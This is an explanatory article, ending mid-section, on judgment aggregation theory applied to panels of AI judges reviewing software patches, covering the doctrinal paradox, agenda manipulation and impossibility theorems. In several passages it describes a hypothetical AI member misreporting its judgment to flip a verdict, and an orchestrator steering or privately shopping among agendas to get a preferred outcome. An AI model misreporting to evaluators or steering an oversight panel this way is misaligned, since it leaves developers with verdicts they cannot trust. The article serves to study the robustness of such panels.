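# How agenda setters and strategic members can steer the verdicts of AI committees

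## How a committee's yes/no answers are combined, and who can interfere

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' answers to several connected yes/no questions into one set of answers. Legal scholars started it by asking how courts with more than one judge reach decisions. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since made it a formal branch of social choice theory, the general study of collective decisions. The theory does not require the members to be human. Developers now often ask several AI models the same questions about an essay, a legal memo or a change to a program, and combine the replies into one verdict.

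Dietrich and List (2026) note in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that their analysis is also relevant to non-human groups. They examine three challenges: reasonable methods can produce inconsistent collective judgments, many methods are open to strategic voting, and some are poor at tracking the truth. Because of the first two, a verdict can depend on which questions somebody chose to ask, how the answers are combined, who sits on the committee, and whether every member reports sincerely, as well as on what the members believe.

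A committee is a group of two or more models or people, called members, whose separate answers are combined into one verdict. A judge panel is a committee that evaluates outputs, usually those of another model. The orchestrator is the program or person that words the questions, picks the members and combines their answers. *RoPoLL* (2026) defines a panel of large language models (LLMs) more formally, as a finite collection of judges that share one scoring rubric but run on different underlying models.

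### Committees in practice

*Adversarial Review* (2026) prints the full instructions for a committee that reviews software changes under a protocol called MARS. Three reviewer agents work in parallel, and each sees the original request and the proposed change but not the other reviews. Each reviewer is told to work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed change, then check it for missed edge cases, regressions and unrelated additions, and return "accept" or "reject" with reasons. Another agent then reads the three reviews and issues one decision. If the reviewers disagree, that agent should prefer the position backed by concrete evidence about the proposed change, so one well-documented rejection can override two acceptances.

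The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a simpler design, in which three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) vote on each assertion and the majority decides. It also tested how much each judge matters by removing one at a time and checking whether the other two agreed. The remaining pair disagreed least often when Gemini was removed, on 11.1% of items, so each judge had the deciding vote on at least that share of items.

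Not every team of models is a committee in this sense. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes agents that search a code change for bugs in parallel, check what they find to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest. The agents produce a list of findings, and a human still decides whether to approve the change.

### Vote, judge or consensus

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems of several language models reach an answer by majority vote, a single judge's decision, or consensus.

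The simplest way to combine the judges' answers is to take a vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), a label wins if at least two of three judges choose it, and the verdict is "undefined" if no label gets two votes. Votes can also be weighted by each model's stated confidence. In one experiment that Tillmann reviewed, this did slightly better than a plain vote once the researchers had corrected for the models' general overconfidence. When judges give scores instead of yes or no, the median serves the same purpose as a majority vote, because one unusually harsh or lenient score out of three cannot pull the result away from the other two.

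In Tillmann's classification, a judge is a single agent that decides after hearing the others. Using a judge guarantees that the process ends, and in one study it beat majority voting on the cases that debate had left unresolved. But any bias in the judge, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, passes directly into the verdict.

Consensus means that no member disagrees with the proposed answer. Discussion can stall before reaching it, so almost all systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. The debate version of SLMJury runs for at most five rounds and then takes the majority answer. Unlike a simple vote, discussion lets members revise their answers before they are counted, but the revisions may not improve the verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared voting with deliberation among LLM judges and reached the conclusion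 stated in its title.

All of this concerns one question at a time. The trouble starts when the questions are linked.

### Three models judge a patch

Suppose models A, B and C must judge whether a software patch is free of faults (proposition *c*). This proposition is true exactly when the patch has no functional fault (*p*) and no security fault (*q*).

This structure resembles how engineers already check patches. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for models that repair real vulnerabilities, reruns a security test after the patch to see whether the vulnerability is gone, then runs unit tests to see whether the patch broke anything. *SecProbe* (2026) adds model judgment to tests of this kind. Two separate model calls, neither given the other's score, score the same patch on whether it removes the root cause and preserves the required function. A human security expert steps in when the scores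 differ by more than 20 points.

The three models answer as follows.

| | *p*: no functional fault | *q*: no security fault | *c*: free of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Member A finds no fault in the patch. B finds a security fault and C finds a functional one, so both reject it. Each member's answers are consistent. But two of the three accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two reject *c*, so by majority vote the committee holds that the patch has no functional fault and no security fault, yet is faulty.

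The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in appeal courts and call it the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many* (1993). In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach of it, and three judges split exactly as A, B and C do. The court can vote on each issue and derive the outcome, or it can vote on the outcome directly. Kornhauser and Sager observe in *The Many as One* (2004) that these two voting protocols give the same outcome in most cases. In the paradoxical cases, the choice between them decides who wins.

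Sticking to one of the two protocols does not remove a more general difficulty that the philosopher Philip Pettit saw. A group that follows its majority on every proposition can end up with inconsistent views, whether or not anybody has labelled some of the propositions as reasons and another as the outcome. Endriss (2016) explains this with the same table in *Judgment Aggregation*.

The inconsistency doesn't always matter. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Two want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is nearby. If the friends voted first on whether quality or convenience should count, and then on which restaurant is better by that test, they would end up at a rib place instead. Nobody would think they ought to go there, because people are entitled to their preferences whatever their reasons. But a judgment is right or wrong by an external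 standard. The patch either has a fault or it does not, so at least one of the committee's three majority answers must be false, and somebody has to decide which one to give up.

### The formal terms

The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, on which the committee must say yes or no. For the patch, it contains *p*, *q*, *c* and their negations. A judgment set is one member's answers to the whole agenda. It is complete if it includes an answer on every proposition, and consistent if all the answers could be true together. Three propositions allow eight combinations of yes and no, but the link between them rules out four. The remaining four are A's set (yes, yes, yes), B's (yes, no, no), C's (no, yes, no), and (no, no, no), which no member holds.

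A profile is the list of all members' judgment sets, here the first three rows of the table. An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to a collective judgment set, so the same answers always produce the same result. The theory normally assumes that each member's own set is complete and consistent. Language models may not always meet this assumption, so a careful orchestrator would check their sets before combining them.

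Some working committees do not fit the definition of a rule. In the MARS design, the last agent reads the reviewers' arguments as well as their decisions, so two patches could receive the same three answers but different verdicts because the written justifications differed. Reading the arguments may well be a strength, but theorems about aggregation rules do not apply directly to that last step.

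### Three rules, three results

The premise-based rule takes a majority vote on the premises and deduces the conclusion. If *p* and *q* are the premises, each passes by two votes to one, so *c* follows and the committee accepts the patch, even though two of its three members would reject it. The rule always yields a complete and consistent result when, as here, the premises are the basic propositions from which the rest of the agenda is built.

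The conclusion-based rule takes a majority vote on the conclusion alone. The committee rejects the patch two to one. It forms no collective view on *p* or *q*, so it cannot tell the developer what to repair.

The Kemeny rule selects the consistent judgment set that has the fewest total disagreements with the members. It compares each of the four possible sets with each member's judgments and counts the propositions on which they differ.

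| Candidate verdict (*p*, *q*, *c*) | Differences from A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three sets tie, so an orchestrator that needs a single verdict must add a tie-breaking rule. Two of the tied sets reject the patch and one accepts it, so whoever writes the tie-breaker decides whether the patch is accepted. The majority set (yes, yes, no) would beat every candidate, with one disagreement per member and a total of 3, but the aggregation rule excludes it because it is inconsistent. *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) contains an example with the same tie, about three judges and an alleged bribe.

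A consensus rule doesn't solve the problem either. If the committee adopts only what all three members accept, it adopts nothing, since each proposition and each negation has at least one opponent. A sequential rule settles propositions one by one and lets earlier results constrain later ones, so the order can change the verdict.

None of these procedures misapplies the members' answers. The same profile supports acceptance, rejection, a tie and silence.

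### Properties one might want from a rule

Theorists compare rules by their properties. One such property is anonymity, which means that the verdict depends only on the answers and would stay the same if A and B swapped judgment sets. The plainest violation is a dictatorship, a rule that always outputs the judgment set of one fixed member. A dictatorship is sometimes less bad than its name suggests. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) generally favours panels of three or four models from different families, but concedes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. It counters that one rarely knows in advance which member is the strongest.

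Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. If the committee accepts *p* when A and B vote yes and C votes no, it must still accept *p* if C switches to yes.

Independence requires that the collective answer on a proposition depend only on the members' answers to that proposition. The premise-based rule violates this. Suppose C looks at the patch again and finds a security fault in addition to the functional one. C still rejects the patch, so nobody's answer on *c* has changed. But *q* has lost its majority, so the premise-based verdict on *c* flips from yes to no.

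Whether violating independence is a defect depends on what one wants. If the reasons matter, new evidence about a reason should be able to change the conclusion. But this also lets somebody change the answer to one question by influencing the answer to another. The Kemeny rule violates independence too. The conclusion-based rule respects it but leaves the premises undecided. A majority vote on every proposition also respects it but can produce contradictory verdicts. Impossibility theorems show that these trade-offs are not peculiar to the patch example.

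### Orchestrators and members

Baumeister and colleagues distinguish between judges who interfere and outsiders who try to influence the result. For AI committees, the natural division is between the member and the orchestrator, because they can affect different things.

An orchestrator can change the verdict even when every member reports sincerely. With the patch profile, it can get an acceptance by asking for votes on *p* and *q*, or a rejection by asking for votes on *c*. It can also replace a member or regroup the questions. Social choice theorists use the term "control" for changing the outcome through the structure of the vote rather than the votes themselves.

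A member can influence the verdict only through its own answers. It misreports when it submits a judgment set other than the one it holds. In the example, the premise-based rule would lead the committee to accept a patch that B judges insecure. If B also falsely reports a functional fault, *p* loses its majority and the committee rejects the patch, which B considers the right answer on *c*.

Agenda setters and strategic members need not be saboteurs, but some researchers prepare for sabotage. RoPoLL examines which ways of combining scores stay accurate when some judges fail arbitrarily, possibly adversarially, and finds that no method can be safe once corrupted judges form a majority. But on linked yes/no questions, B shows that one member out of three can be enough to change a verdict, because the sincere members are already divided.

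Much interference is deliberate and open, however. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models as legal advisers, removes a judge from the panel when it comes from the same vendor as the model under test. It takes the median score when three judges remain and the mean when two do. By the paper's own calculation, using the mean throughout would have moved two headline scores by about 0.04 on average across 168,383 three-judge observations. On the two dimensions that call for the most professional judgment, more than half of the observations would have moved by over 0.05. The median is well justified, but the orchestrator's decision to use it still changes results. Tillmann describes a more intrusive design, in which "secretary" agents switch off members that disagree with the emerging consensus.

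Members can also misreport by design. In one experiment Tillmann reviews, researchers gave debating models instructions that ranged from requiring them to agree to saying they "must disagree with each other on every point". A model told to disagree on every point may argue for an answer it would not give if asked alone. The best results came with fairly high, but not total, disagreement.

Much interference is plain error. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three LLM judges that decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. In 27 cases from one fact-checking dataset, the panel wrongly ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim. All three judges made the mistake in 14 of these cases. In the other 13, one judge correctly declined to take a side, but the other two outvoted it. A stricter rule, which let the panel take a side only if no judge reported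 a conflict, caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but accuracy on the clear-cut claims was 67%, against a baseline of 78%.

Committee members also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence bears on another, and found that because of their shared mistakes, the panel provided only about as much information as two independent voters. An orchestrator that treats nine matching answers as nine independent confirmations will be far too confident, even if no one is manipulating the committee.

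An aggregation rule uses only the members' answers, so their reasons for giving those answers don't affect the result. If B reports a functional fault that isn't there, *p* fails whether B is lying, has misread the code or is following an instruction to be strict.

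## Choosing which questions are asked

A committee can reach a verdict that most of its members reject even if every member answers truthfully. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) begins with a central bank board that decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to hold that prices will rise, but knows that most members think they won't. So the chair replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two other propositions, "GDP will grow" and "growth implies inflation".

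| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | yes | no | no | no |
| GDP will grow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Growth implies inflation | yes | yes | no | yes |

Both new propositions pass, each with a different majority, and together they entail that prices will rise. Member 2 can accept "growth implies inflation" while expecting neither, because it means only that prices will rise if GDP grows. The chair has turned an explicit no into an implicit yes, although every member answered sincerely. Dietrich leaves open whether the chair believes that inflation is coming or just wants the higher interest rates that would follow from the board's finding.

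In an AI committee the orchestrator usually sets the agenda, and it can do the same thing to the patch.

### What an agenda settles

A committee that accepts *p* (no functional fault) and *q* (no security fault) has also committed itself to *c* (free of faults), even if nobody asked about *c*. In Dietrich's terms, an agenda settles a proposition if every complete and consistent set of answers to the agenda entails either that proposition or its negation. The agenda's scope is the set of all propositions it settles, including any that can be built from the agenda's propositions with "not", "and" and "or". An agenda with just *p* and *q* therefore has *c* in its scope, but an agenda with just *c* does not settle *p*, because a committee that rejects the patch may have found either kind of fault.

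Two agendas are equivalent if they have the same scope. They pose the same decision problem in different words, but the choice between them is not harmless. We can see this by adding a proposition *s* to the patch example: the patch has either both kinds of fault or neither.

| | *p*: no functional fault | *q*: no security fault | *s*: both kinds or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
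| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers to any two of these three questions determine the answer to the third, and to *c* as well. If the orchestrator asks about *p* and *q*, the committee finds no fault of either kind, which is A's view. If it asks about *p* and *s*, the committee finds no functional fault but exactly one kind of fault, so the patch must have a security fault, which is B's view. Asking about *q* and *s* produces C's view. The orchestrator can therefore get any member's verdict by choosing which pair to ask about.

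Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, see no general reason to expect that every decision has one privileged formulation. One could object that *s* is contrived and that *p* and *q* are the natural questions, but this objection is harder to make in their example, the German parliament's 1991 debate on whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. The motions included moving the parliament, moving the seat of government, and keeping the two in the same place. Any two of the three could serve as the basic questions, and a three-member committee that splits as A, B and C do will move both institutions under one choice and not under another.

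Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, calls a change of agenda "logical" if it keeps the scope the same. The central bank chair's change did not meet this condition, because the board would have had no view on inflation if it had predicted no growth but accepted the implication. A chair who has to leave the inflation question settled could instead ask whether growth and inflation will either both occur or both fail to occur. Members 1 and 2 would say yes, and since the board also expects growth, inflation would follow.

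### Three kinds of agenda-insensitivity

Dietrich studies whether a committee can resist such moves by considering an aggregation system, which assigns an aggregation rule to each agenda the agenda setter could feasibly choose. The rule may differ between agendas.

A system has basic agenda-insensitivity if any two feasible agendas lead to the same collective answer on every proposition that appears on both. Suppose the orchestrator takes a majority vote when it asks only about *c*, and uses the premise-based rule when it asks about *p*, *q* and *c*. This system lacks the property, because the two rules give opposite verdicts on the patch. Majority voting on the pairs in the last table has it, because the majority accepts *p* whether it is paired with *q* or *s*. The verdict on the patch still changes with the pair, but the property doesn't cover that change because *c* is on neither agenda.

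Full agenda-insensitivity extends the guarantee to every proposition in the scope of both agendas. The pairs fail this test because *p* and *q* together imply that the patch has no faults, while *p* and *s* together imply that it has at least one.

Focal agenda-insensitivity protects only propositions that every member accepts, explicitly or by implication. Majority voting can violate even this weak requirement, reversing a judgment that all the members share. Suppose member A reports a fault in the login code, B one in the payment code and C one in the logging code, and each finds the other two components sound. If the orchestrator asks whether there is a fault anywhere, all three say yes. If it asks about the components one by one, the committee finds each sound by two votes to one and clears the whole patch, with no contradiction in its collective answers that might alert anyone.

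### What each kind requires

Dietrich proves that a system has basic insensitivity exactly when it is coherent and each of its rules is independent. A system is coherent if, whenever the agenda setter adds questions, there is at least one way the members might answer them that leaves all the committee's old answers unchanged. An orchestrator might accept *c* by simple majority when it asks about *c* alone, but require unanimity once it adds a question about documentation. Each rule may be independent, but the system is not coherent.

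The proof uses single-question agendas, all of which Dietrich assumes to be feasible. When *c* is the only question, its answer can depend only on the members' answers to *c*. If *c* must receive the same answer in a longer agenda, that answer too can depend only on the members' answers to *c*.

Full insensitivity requires stronger forms of the same two conditions. Independence must hold on the whole scope, so that even the committee's implied answer to an unasked question depends only on the members' explicit or implied answers to that question. Majority voting on *p* and *q* violates this, just as the premise-based rule violates ordinary independence, because the verdict on *c* can flip even though no member has changed its answer on *c*. The system must also be strongly coherent, meaning that it changes coherently whenever the scope grows, even if the new agenda does not contain the old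 one. Equivalent agendas must therefore have equivalent rules.

Dietrich pairs focal insensitivity with a mild assumption called unanimity preservation, under which the committee adopts any judgment set that all its members submit. Together, the two conditions amount to implicit consensus preservation, which requires that if every member's answers entail a proposition in the scope, the committee's answers entail it too.

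A committee that preserves implicit consensus always adopts some member's entire judgment set. If the members are A, B and C, each member's answers entail the proposition "A's whole judgment set is correct, or B's is, or C's is". The committee's answers must then entail it too, and because they are complete, they must match one of the three sets. This doesn't necessarily make anyone a dictator, since the committee can adopt a different member's set each time.

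Familiar methods violate the condition. Suppose three models rank four patches and all put patch X second. Each of the other patches gets one first, one third and one fourth place. The models implicitly agree that X is second best. But the Borda rule, which awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, puts X first, with six points to the others' four each.

### Why independence and consensus lead to a dictator

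A group of members is winning on a proposition if the committee accepts the proposition whenever exactly the members of that group accept it. Independence makes this definition usable because members' answers on other propositions cannot affect the result. For example, under majority voting with three members, any two members are a winning group on every proposition.

When some group accepts both *p* and *q* in the patch agenda (*p*, *q* and *c*) and everyone else rejects both, all members implicitly agree that *p* and *q* have the same answer. If the committee's rule is independent and preserves implicit consensus, the committee must give them the same answer, so the group wins on both or on neither. The same reasoning links *p* with not-*q*, because a member can also accept both of these or reject both, and it links *p* with *c*. Chaining these links shows that the same groups win on all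 three propositions and on their negations.

So a group wins exactly when the rest of the committee does not, because otherwise the committee would sometimes accept both a proposition and its negation, or neither. Suppose no model wins alone. Then every pair wins. In the original answers, A and B accept *p*, so *p* passes, and A and C accept *q*, so *q* passes. To be consistent, the committee must then accept *c*, which only A accepts. But that means A wins alone, which contradicts the assumption.

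So at least one model, which we can call A, wins alone. No other model can also win alone. If C could, A might be the only one to accept *p* and C the only one to accept *q*, and the committee would have to accept *c* with nobody in favour. Since B and C each lose when alone, A wins with either of them as well as without them, so A is a dictator.

Dietrich's general proof uses the same reasoning for any committee of three or more members. If two groups are winning, the members they share also form a winning group, and in a finite committee, repeating this step leaves a winning group of one person. The argument works for all agendas except tiny and nested ones. A tiny agenda has at most two issues, where an issue is a proposition and its negation. In a nested agenda, the propositions form a chain in which each entails the next.

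When a committee votes on only two questions, the majorities on each must share at least one member. That member agrees with the committee on both questions, so the committee's answers are consistent if that member's are. This is why the committee's answers to each pair of questions about the patch matched the view of one of the models.

### When basic insensitivity alone is enough

Basic insensitivity on its own does not require the committee to respect implicit consensus, so another argument is needed to show that the same groups win on every proposition. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, use chains of conditional entailment. One proposition conditionally entails another if it entails it together with additional propositions on the agenda, which must be compatible with the first proposition and with the negation of the second. Suppose everyone accepts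 these additional propositions, and a group that wins on the first proposition accepts both the first and the second while everyone else rejects both. The committee accepts the first proposition because the group wins on it, and the additional propositions because everyone accepts them. It must therefore accept the second, which only the group accepts, so the group wins on that proposition too.

An agenda is path-connected if such chains lead from every proposition on it to every other, leaving aside tautologies and contradictions. It is pair-negatable if it contains a minimal inconsistent set of propositions (one that becomes consistent if any single proposition is removed) that also becomes consistent when two of its propositions are replaced by their negations. An agenda with both properties is strongly connected. On strongly connected agendas, dictatorships are the only independent rules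 that preserve unanimity. With three or more members, every other agenda allows a non-dictatorial rule that is independent and preserves unanimity.

The standard example of a strongly connected agenda is a ranking of three or more options. If Y is better than Z, then X being better than Y implies that X is also better than Z, and chains of such inferences connect every comparison to every other. Dietrich and List derive the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which covers rankings, as a special case. The theorem applies directly to a judge panel that compares three or more outputs in pairs and must produce a strict ranking.

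Pair-negatability is there to exclude some odd rules. The agenda *p*, *q* and *s* is path-connected but not pair-negatable. On that agenda, a three-member committee could accept only the propositions that an odd number of members accept, and its answers would always be consistent. With the answers above, it would reject *p* and *q*, which have two supporters each, and accept *s*, which has one. This rule is undesirable, but it is independent, preserves unanimity and has no dictator.

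The Arrow-like theorem doesn't apply to the agenda *p*, *q* and *c*, because the agenda isn't path-connected. No negative answer helps to establish a positive one. For example, finding a fault never helps to show that the patch has no fault. So a committee can use a rule that accepts each of the three propositions if all members accept it, and rejects it otherwise. This rule is independent, and its answers are always consistent, because everybody accepts *c* exactly when everybody accepts both *p* and *q*.

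With the answers of A, B and C, however, the rule rejects all three propositions and so reports both a functional and a security fault, even though every member thinks the patch has at most one kind of fault. The rule has overridden an implicit consensus, and any independent rule without a dictator must sometimes do so on this agenda. This is why the Arrow-like theorem does not apply to *p*, *q* and *c* but Dietrich's does.

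Even the first escape can fail if one more question is added to the agenda. Mongin (2018), in a handbook chapter on judgment aggregation, compares two versions of the contract case. If the judges take the law as given and vote only on the contract, the breach and the damages, the agenda is not path-connected. If they also vote on the legal rule that links the three, the agenda becomes path-connected and the Arrow-like theorem applies. An orchestrator adds the same kind of question when it asks its models to confirm the acceptance criterion ("is a patch free of faults exactly when it has neither kind?"), probably as an extra check.

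### Why full insensitivity is harder still

On every agenda with more than one issue, only dictatorships and constant rules can be fully insensitive. A constant rule returns the same answers whatever the members think. The proof in Dietrich's 2006 paper uses complete descriptions of the world. The patch has four: no fault, a security fault only, a functional fault only, and both. All four are in the scope, so independence on the scope means that whether the committee adopts a description depends only on which members hold it.

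Dietrich first shows that a rule of this kind, unless it is constant, adopts any description the committee holds unanimously, and that a winning description still wins if more members adopt it. Now suppose all members start at "no fault" and switch one at a time. Each member switches to "security fault only" and, if the verdict is still "no fault", then to "both". The verdict must change at some point, because if every member reached "both", the verdict would be "both".

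The verdict cannot change when a member moves on to "both", because that step leaves the supporters of "no fault" as they were. So some member changes the verdict by moving from "no fault" to "security fault only". Every other description has the same supporters as before, so the new verdict can only be "security fault only", which nobody else holds. The other members cannot undo this result, whatever they switch to, so that member can impose "security fault only" against everyone else.

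By the same argument, each of the other descriptions has a member who can impose it. This must be the same member for every description, because otherwise two members could force different verdicts at once.

The three results compare as follows. The first and third also assume unanimity preservation.

| Protection | What the agenda setter cannot reverse | What it requires | Where it forces a dictatorship |
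|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Answers to questions on both agendas | Independence and coherence | Strongly connected agendas |
| Full | Answers that both agendas settle | Independence on the scope and strong coherence | Agendas with more than one issue, unless the rule is constant |
| Basic and focal together | Answers to shared questions, and anything all members accept that both agendas settle | Independence, coherence and implicit consensus preservation | Agendas that are neither nested nor tiny |

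Focal insensitivity alone does not force a dictatorship. A committee can satisfy it by adopting the judgment set that most members hold, with a tie-breaking rule.

### Questions on a scale

Nested agendas are rare in general, but judge panels can easily use them. Suppose an orchestrator rates a fault's severity from 1 to 4 by asking three judges whether it is at most 1, at most 2 and at most 3. A judge who says yes to one of these questions must say yes to the later ones. In this example, judge A puts the severity at 1, B at 2 and C at 4.

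| | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (severity 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| B (severity 2) | no | yes | yes |
| C (severity 4) | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The majority answers put the severity at 2, which is B's view and the median. Each member's answers switch from no to yes at a single point on the scale, and the majority's answers switch where the median member's do. With an odd number of members, majority voting on a nested agenda therefore always returns the judgment set of a median member. This rule is independent, preserves implicit consensus, and treats all members alike. Dropping a threshold would make the verdict less precise but couldn't reverse any of the remaining answers.

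The protection lasts only as long as the orchestrator sticks to threshold questions. If it also asks whether the severity is exactly 2, only B says yes, so the majority says no, although the threshold answers entail yes. If it asked about "exactly 1", "exactly 2" and "more than 2", the majority would reject all three. A corollary of Dietrich's result covers such cases. If a nested agenda is part of a larger feasible agenda that is neither nested nor tiny, basic and focal insensitivity require a dictator on the nested agenda as well. So something must prevent the orchestrator from asking other questions, even if it happens to ask only threshold questions.

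### Is independence worth having?

The argument for independence is that it limits manipulation by the agenda setter. If a rule violates independence, there are two profiles in which the members give the same answers on some proposition but the committee gives different ones. Dietrich (2006) points out that an agenda setter can then reverse the committee's answer in one of those profiles by asking about that proposition alone. Mongin agrees that one can defend independence this way, but notes that it does not block every form of manipulation, since the choice of language can still matter. For example, majority voting on the pairs of questions about the patch satisfies independence, but the orchestrator could still pick the verdict.

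A committee that obeys independence cannot use its acceptance of *p* and *q* as a reason to accept *c*. For this reason Dietrich considers independence problematic even apart from the impossibility theorems, and suggests requiring it only for premises. Dietrich and List also call it debatable, and think their theorems matter mainly because they show which conditions one has to relax. The objection looks strong for the patch, because under the independent rule that worked for *p*, *q* and *c*, the developer would look for two faults when no reviewer had found more than one.

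Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, also consider independence too strong and propose a weaker condition. If an agenda splits into logically unconnected parts, one should be able to compute the verdict on each part separately and combine the results. Under such a rule, an orchestrator could not change the verdict on the patch by adding questions about an unrelated document. It could still choose among *p*, *q* and *s*, which are logically connected. Only some of the rules in the literature satisfy the condition.

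Cariani and colleagues give up independence and try to keep immunity to reframing. They require that the verdict never change when a decision problem is translated into an equivalent set of basic questions. If there are at least two more possible judgment sets than members, every rule that meets this requirement adopts some member's whole judgment set and chooses that member solely by who agrees with whom. The natural example is a plurality vote on whole judgment sets, with ties going to the tied member who comes first on the list. For a committee of three, the theorem needs at least five possible judgment sets. The patch has four, so the theorem would apply once the orchestrator added a third basic question, for example about speed.

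Under this approach, the order of the list would decide the patch, because the three models hold three different judgment sets. Under the same condition on the number of judgment sets, no rule immune to reframing treats all members alike, and every such rule except a dictatorship sometimes lets a member gain by misreporting. Cariani and colleagues conclude that one must accept a dictator, manipulation by voters or dependence on the framing. A committee that may leave questions open can at least treat its members equally by returning all the most popular judgment sets, but this would leave the patch undecided.

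Implicit consensus preservation is open to doubt too. Cariani and colleagues discuss the economist Klaus Nehring's objection that members may all accept an "or" statement for different reasons, and that a committee need not respect such agreement. They reply that Nehring assumes the problem divides into logically independent premises, which not every problem does. But the login, payment and logging components seem to divide in this way. Two models out of three dispute each alleged fault, so the three reports could all be false alarms. Whether the committee should clear the patch then depends on how often its members raise false alarms, which no condition on aggregation rules can determine.

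### How free is the orchestrator?

Real agenda setters have limits. As Dietrich notes, the chair of a bank's board can't remove all financial questions from the agenda, and may not be allowed to put more than a few issues on it. The theory represents such limits by the set of feasible agendas. The proofs of the theorems on what insensitivity requires depend on the assumption that this set includes every single-question agenda. An orchestrator that must ask the same list of questions about every patch can't choose the agenda, so protection against agenda setters is no longer a reason to demand independence (though someone may still decide which answers are binding). The impossibility theorems remain true, but the committee may not need the conditions they concern.

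At the other extreme, an orchestrator that can query the models without limit could try several agendas in private and report only the one whose verdict it prefers. Unlike the central bank chair, it would not need to know the members' views in advance, because it could collect them through its queries.

Dietrich's theorems show where manipulation is possible but do not predict whether an agenda setter will attempt it. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) makes a related point about rankings. It distinguishes control of an agenda's content from control of its structure, and argues that a game-theoretic analysis of how independence relates to content manipulation would have to include how the agenda is formed.

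Checking an agenda in advance can show whether the answers might contradict each other, but not whether the choice of questions steers the verdict. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) studies the "safety of the agenda", a guarantee that the outcome will be consistent whatever the members answer. Under majority voting, the agenda of *p* and *q* is safe, and so is the agenda of *p* and *s*. An auditor who tested both would find nothing wrong, although the committee clears the patch under one and condemns it under the other.

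All these guarantees also assume that the members' judgments stay fixed when the agenda changes. A model's judgment that the patch has a security fault must not depend on whether the orchestrator asks about *q* directly or about *p* and *s*. Dietrich states this assumption and adds that, if it fails, agenda setters can manipulate verdicts in further ways that the theory does not model. The assumption is doubtful for language models, because their answers can shift with the wording of a question.

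If the assumption fails, the impossibility theorems for a single rule still hold, since they concern one agenda at a time, but the positive results are weakened. A threshold vote returns the median view only if each model's answers are consistent across thresholds, and a model that answers each threshold in a separate call might say yes to "at most 2" and no to "at most 3". Even under a dictatorship, an orchestrator can change the verdict if it can change the dictator's answer by rewording the question.

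## Deciding which answers count as premises

An orchestrator that must ask every member a fixed list of questions, in fixed wording, can still choose which answers decide the verdict. The patch passes if the answers on *p* (no functional fault) and *q* (no security fault) decide it, and fails if the answers on *c* (free of faults) do.

The orchestrator may also have several sets of premises to choose from, because one conclusion can have more than one valid analysis.

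### Two ways to divide the same patch

Faults can also be classified by location. Suppose every fault is either in the files that the patch changes or in the files that depend on them. Then the patch is free of faults exactly when the changed files have no faults (*r*) and the dependent files have none (*s*, redefined from here on). This analysis of *c* is as valid as the analysis by kind. The three models answer all five questions.

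| | *p*: no functional fault | *q*: no security fault | *r*: no fault in changed files | *s*: no fault in dependent files | *c*: free of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

B sees security faults in both places, and C sees a functional fault in the changed files only. If the orchestrator sorts the premises by kind, A and B accept *p* and A and C accept *q*, so both premises pass and the committee accepts the patch. If it sorts them by location, A and C accept *s* but only A accepts *r*, so *r* fails and the committee rejects the patch.

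The two counts differ because B and C disagree about the kind of fault but agree on one place where there is a fault. When the premises are sorted by kind of fault, each of them is alone in opposing a premise, whereas their objections to *r* are counted together.

The orchestrator could also mix the two analyses. If *p* and *r* bind, the committee finds no functional fault but some fault in the changed files, so it concludes that the fault is a security fault. If *q* and *r* bind, the same reasoning leads it to conclude that the fault is functional. The developer would get opposite repair instructions in these two cases, from the same fifteen answers. If *q* and *s* bind, the verdict remains undecided, because there could still be a functional fault in the changed files.

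Choosing between the two analyses can get a patch accepted when most members reject it, but it can't block a patch that most members accept. A member who accepts *c* must also accept *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, so if most members accept *c*, every premise passes and the committee accepts the patch under either analysis.

The Kemeny rule counts all answers equally, so it avoids the choice of premises, but someone must still choose which questions to count. On *p*, *q* and *c* alone, the rule produced a three-way tie. On all five questions, two judgment sets tie with six disagreements each, and both reject the patch. One is C's own set, and the other puts a security fault in the changed files only. The only set that accepts the patch, A's, has seven disagreements. This result depends on counting the location questions. Cariani and colleagues point out that rules based on a distance between judgment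 sets are generally sensitive to how the problem is described.

### What may count as a premise

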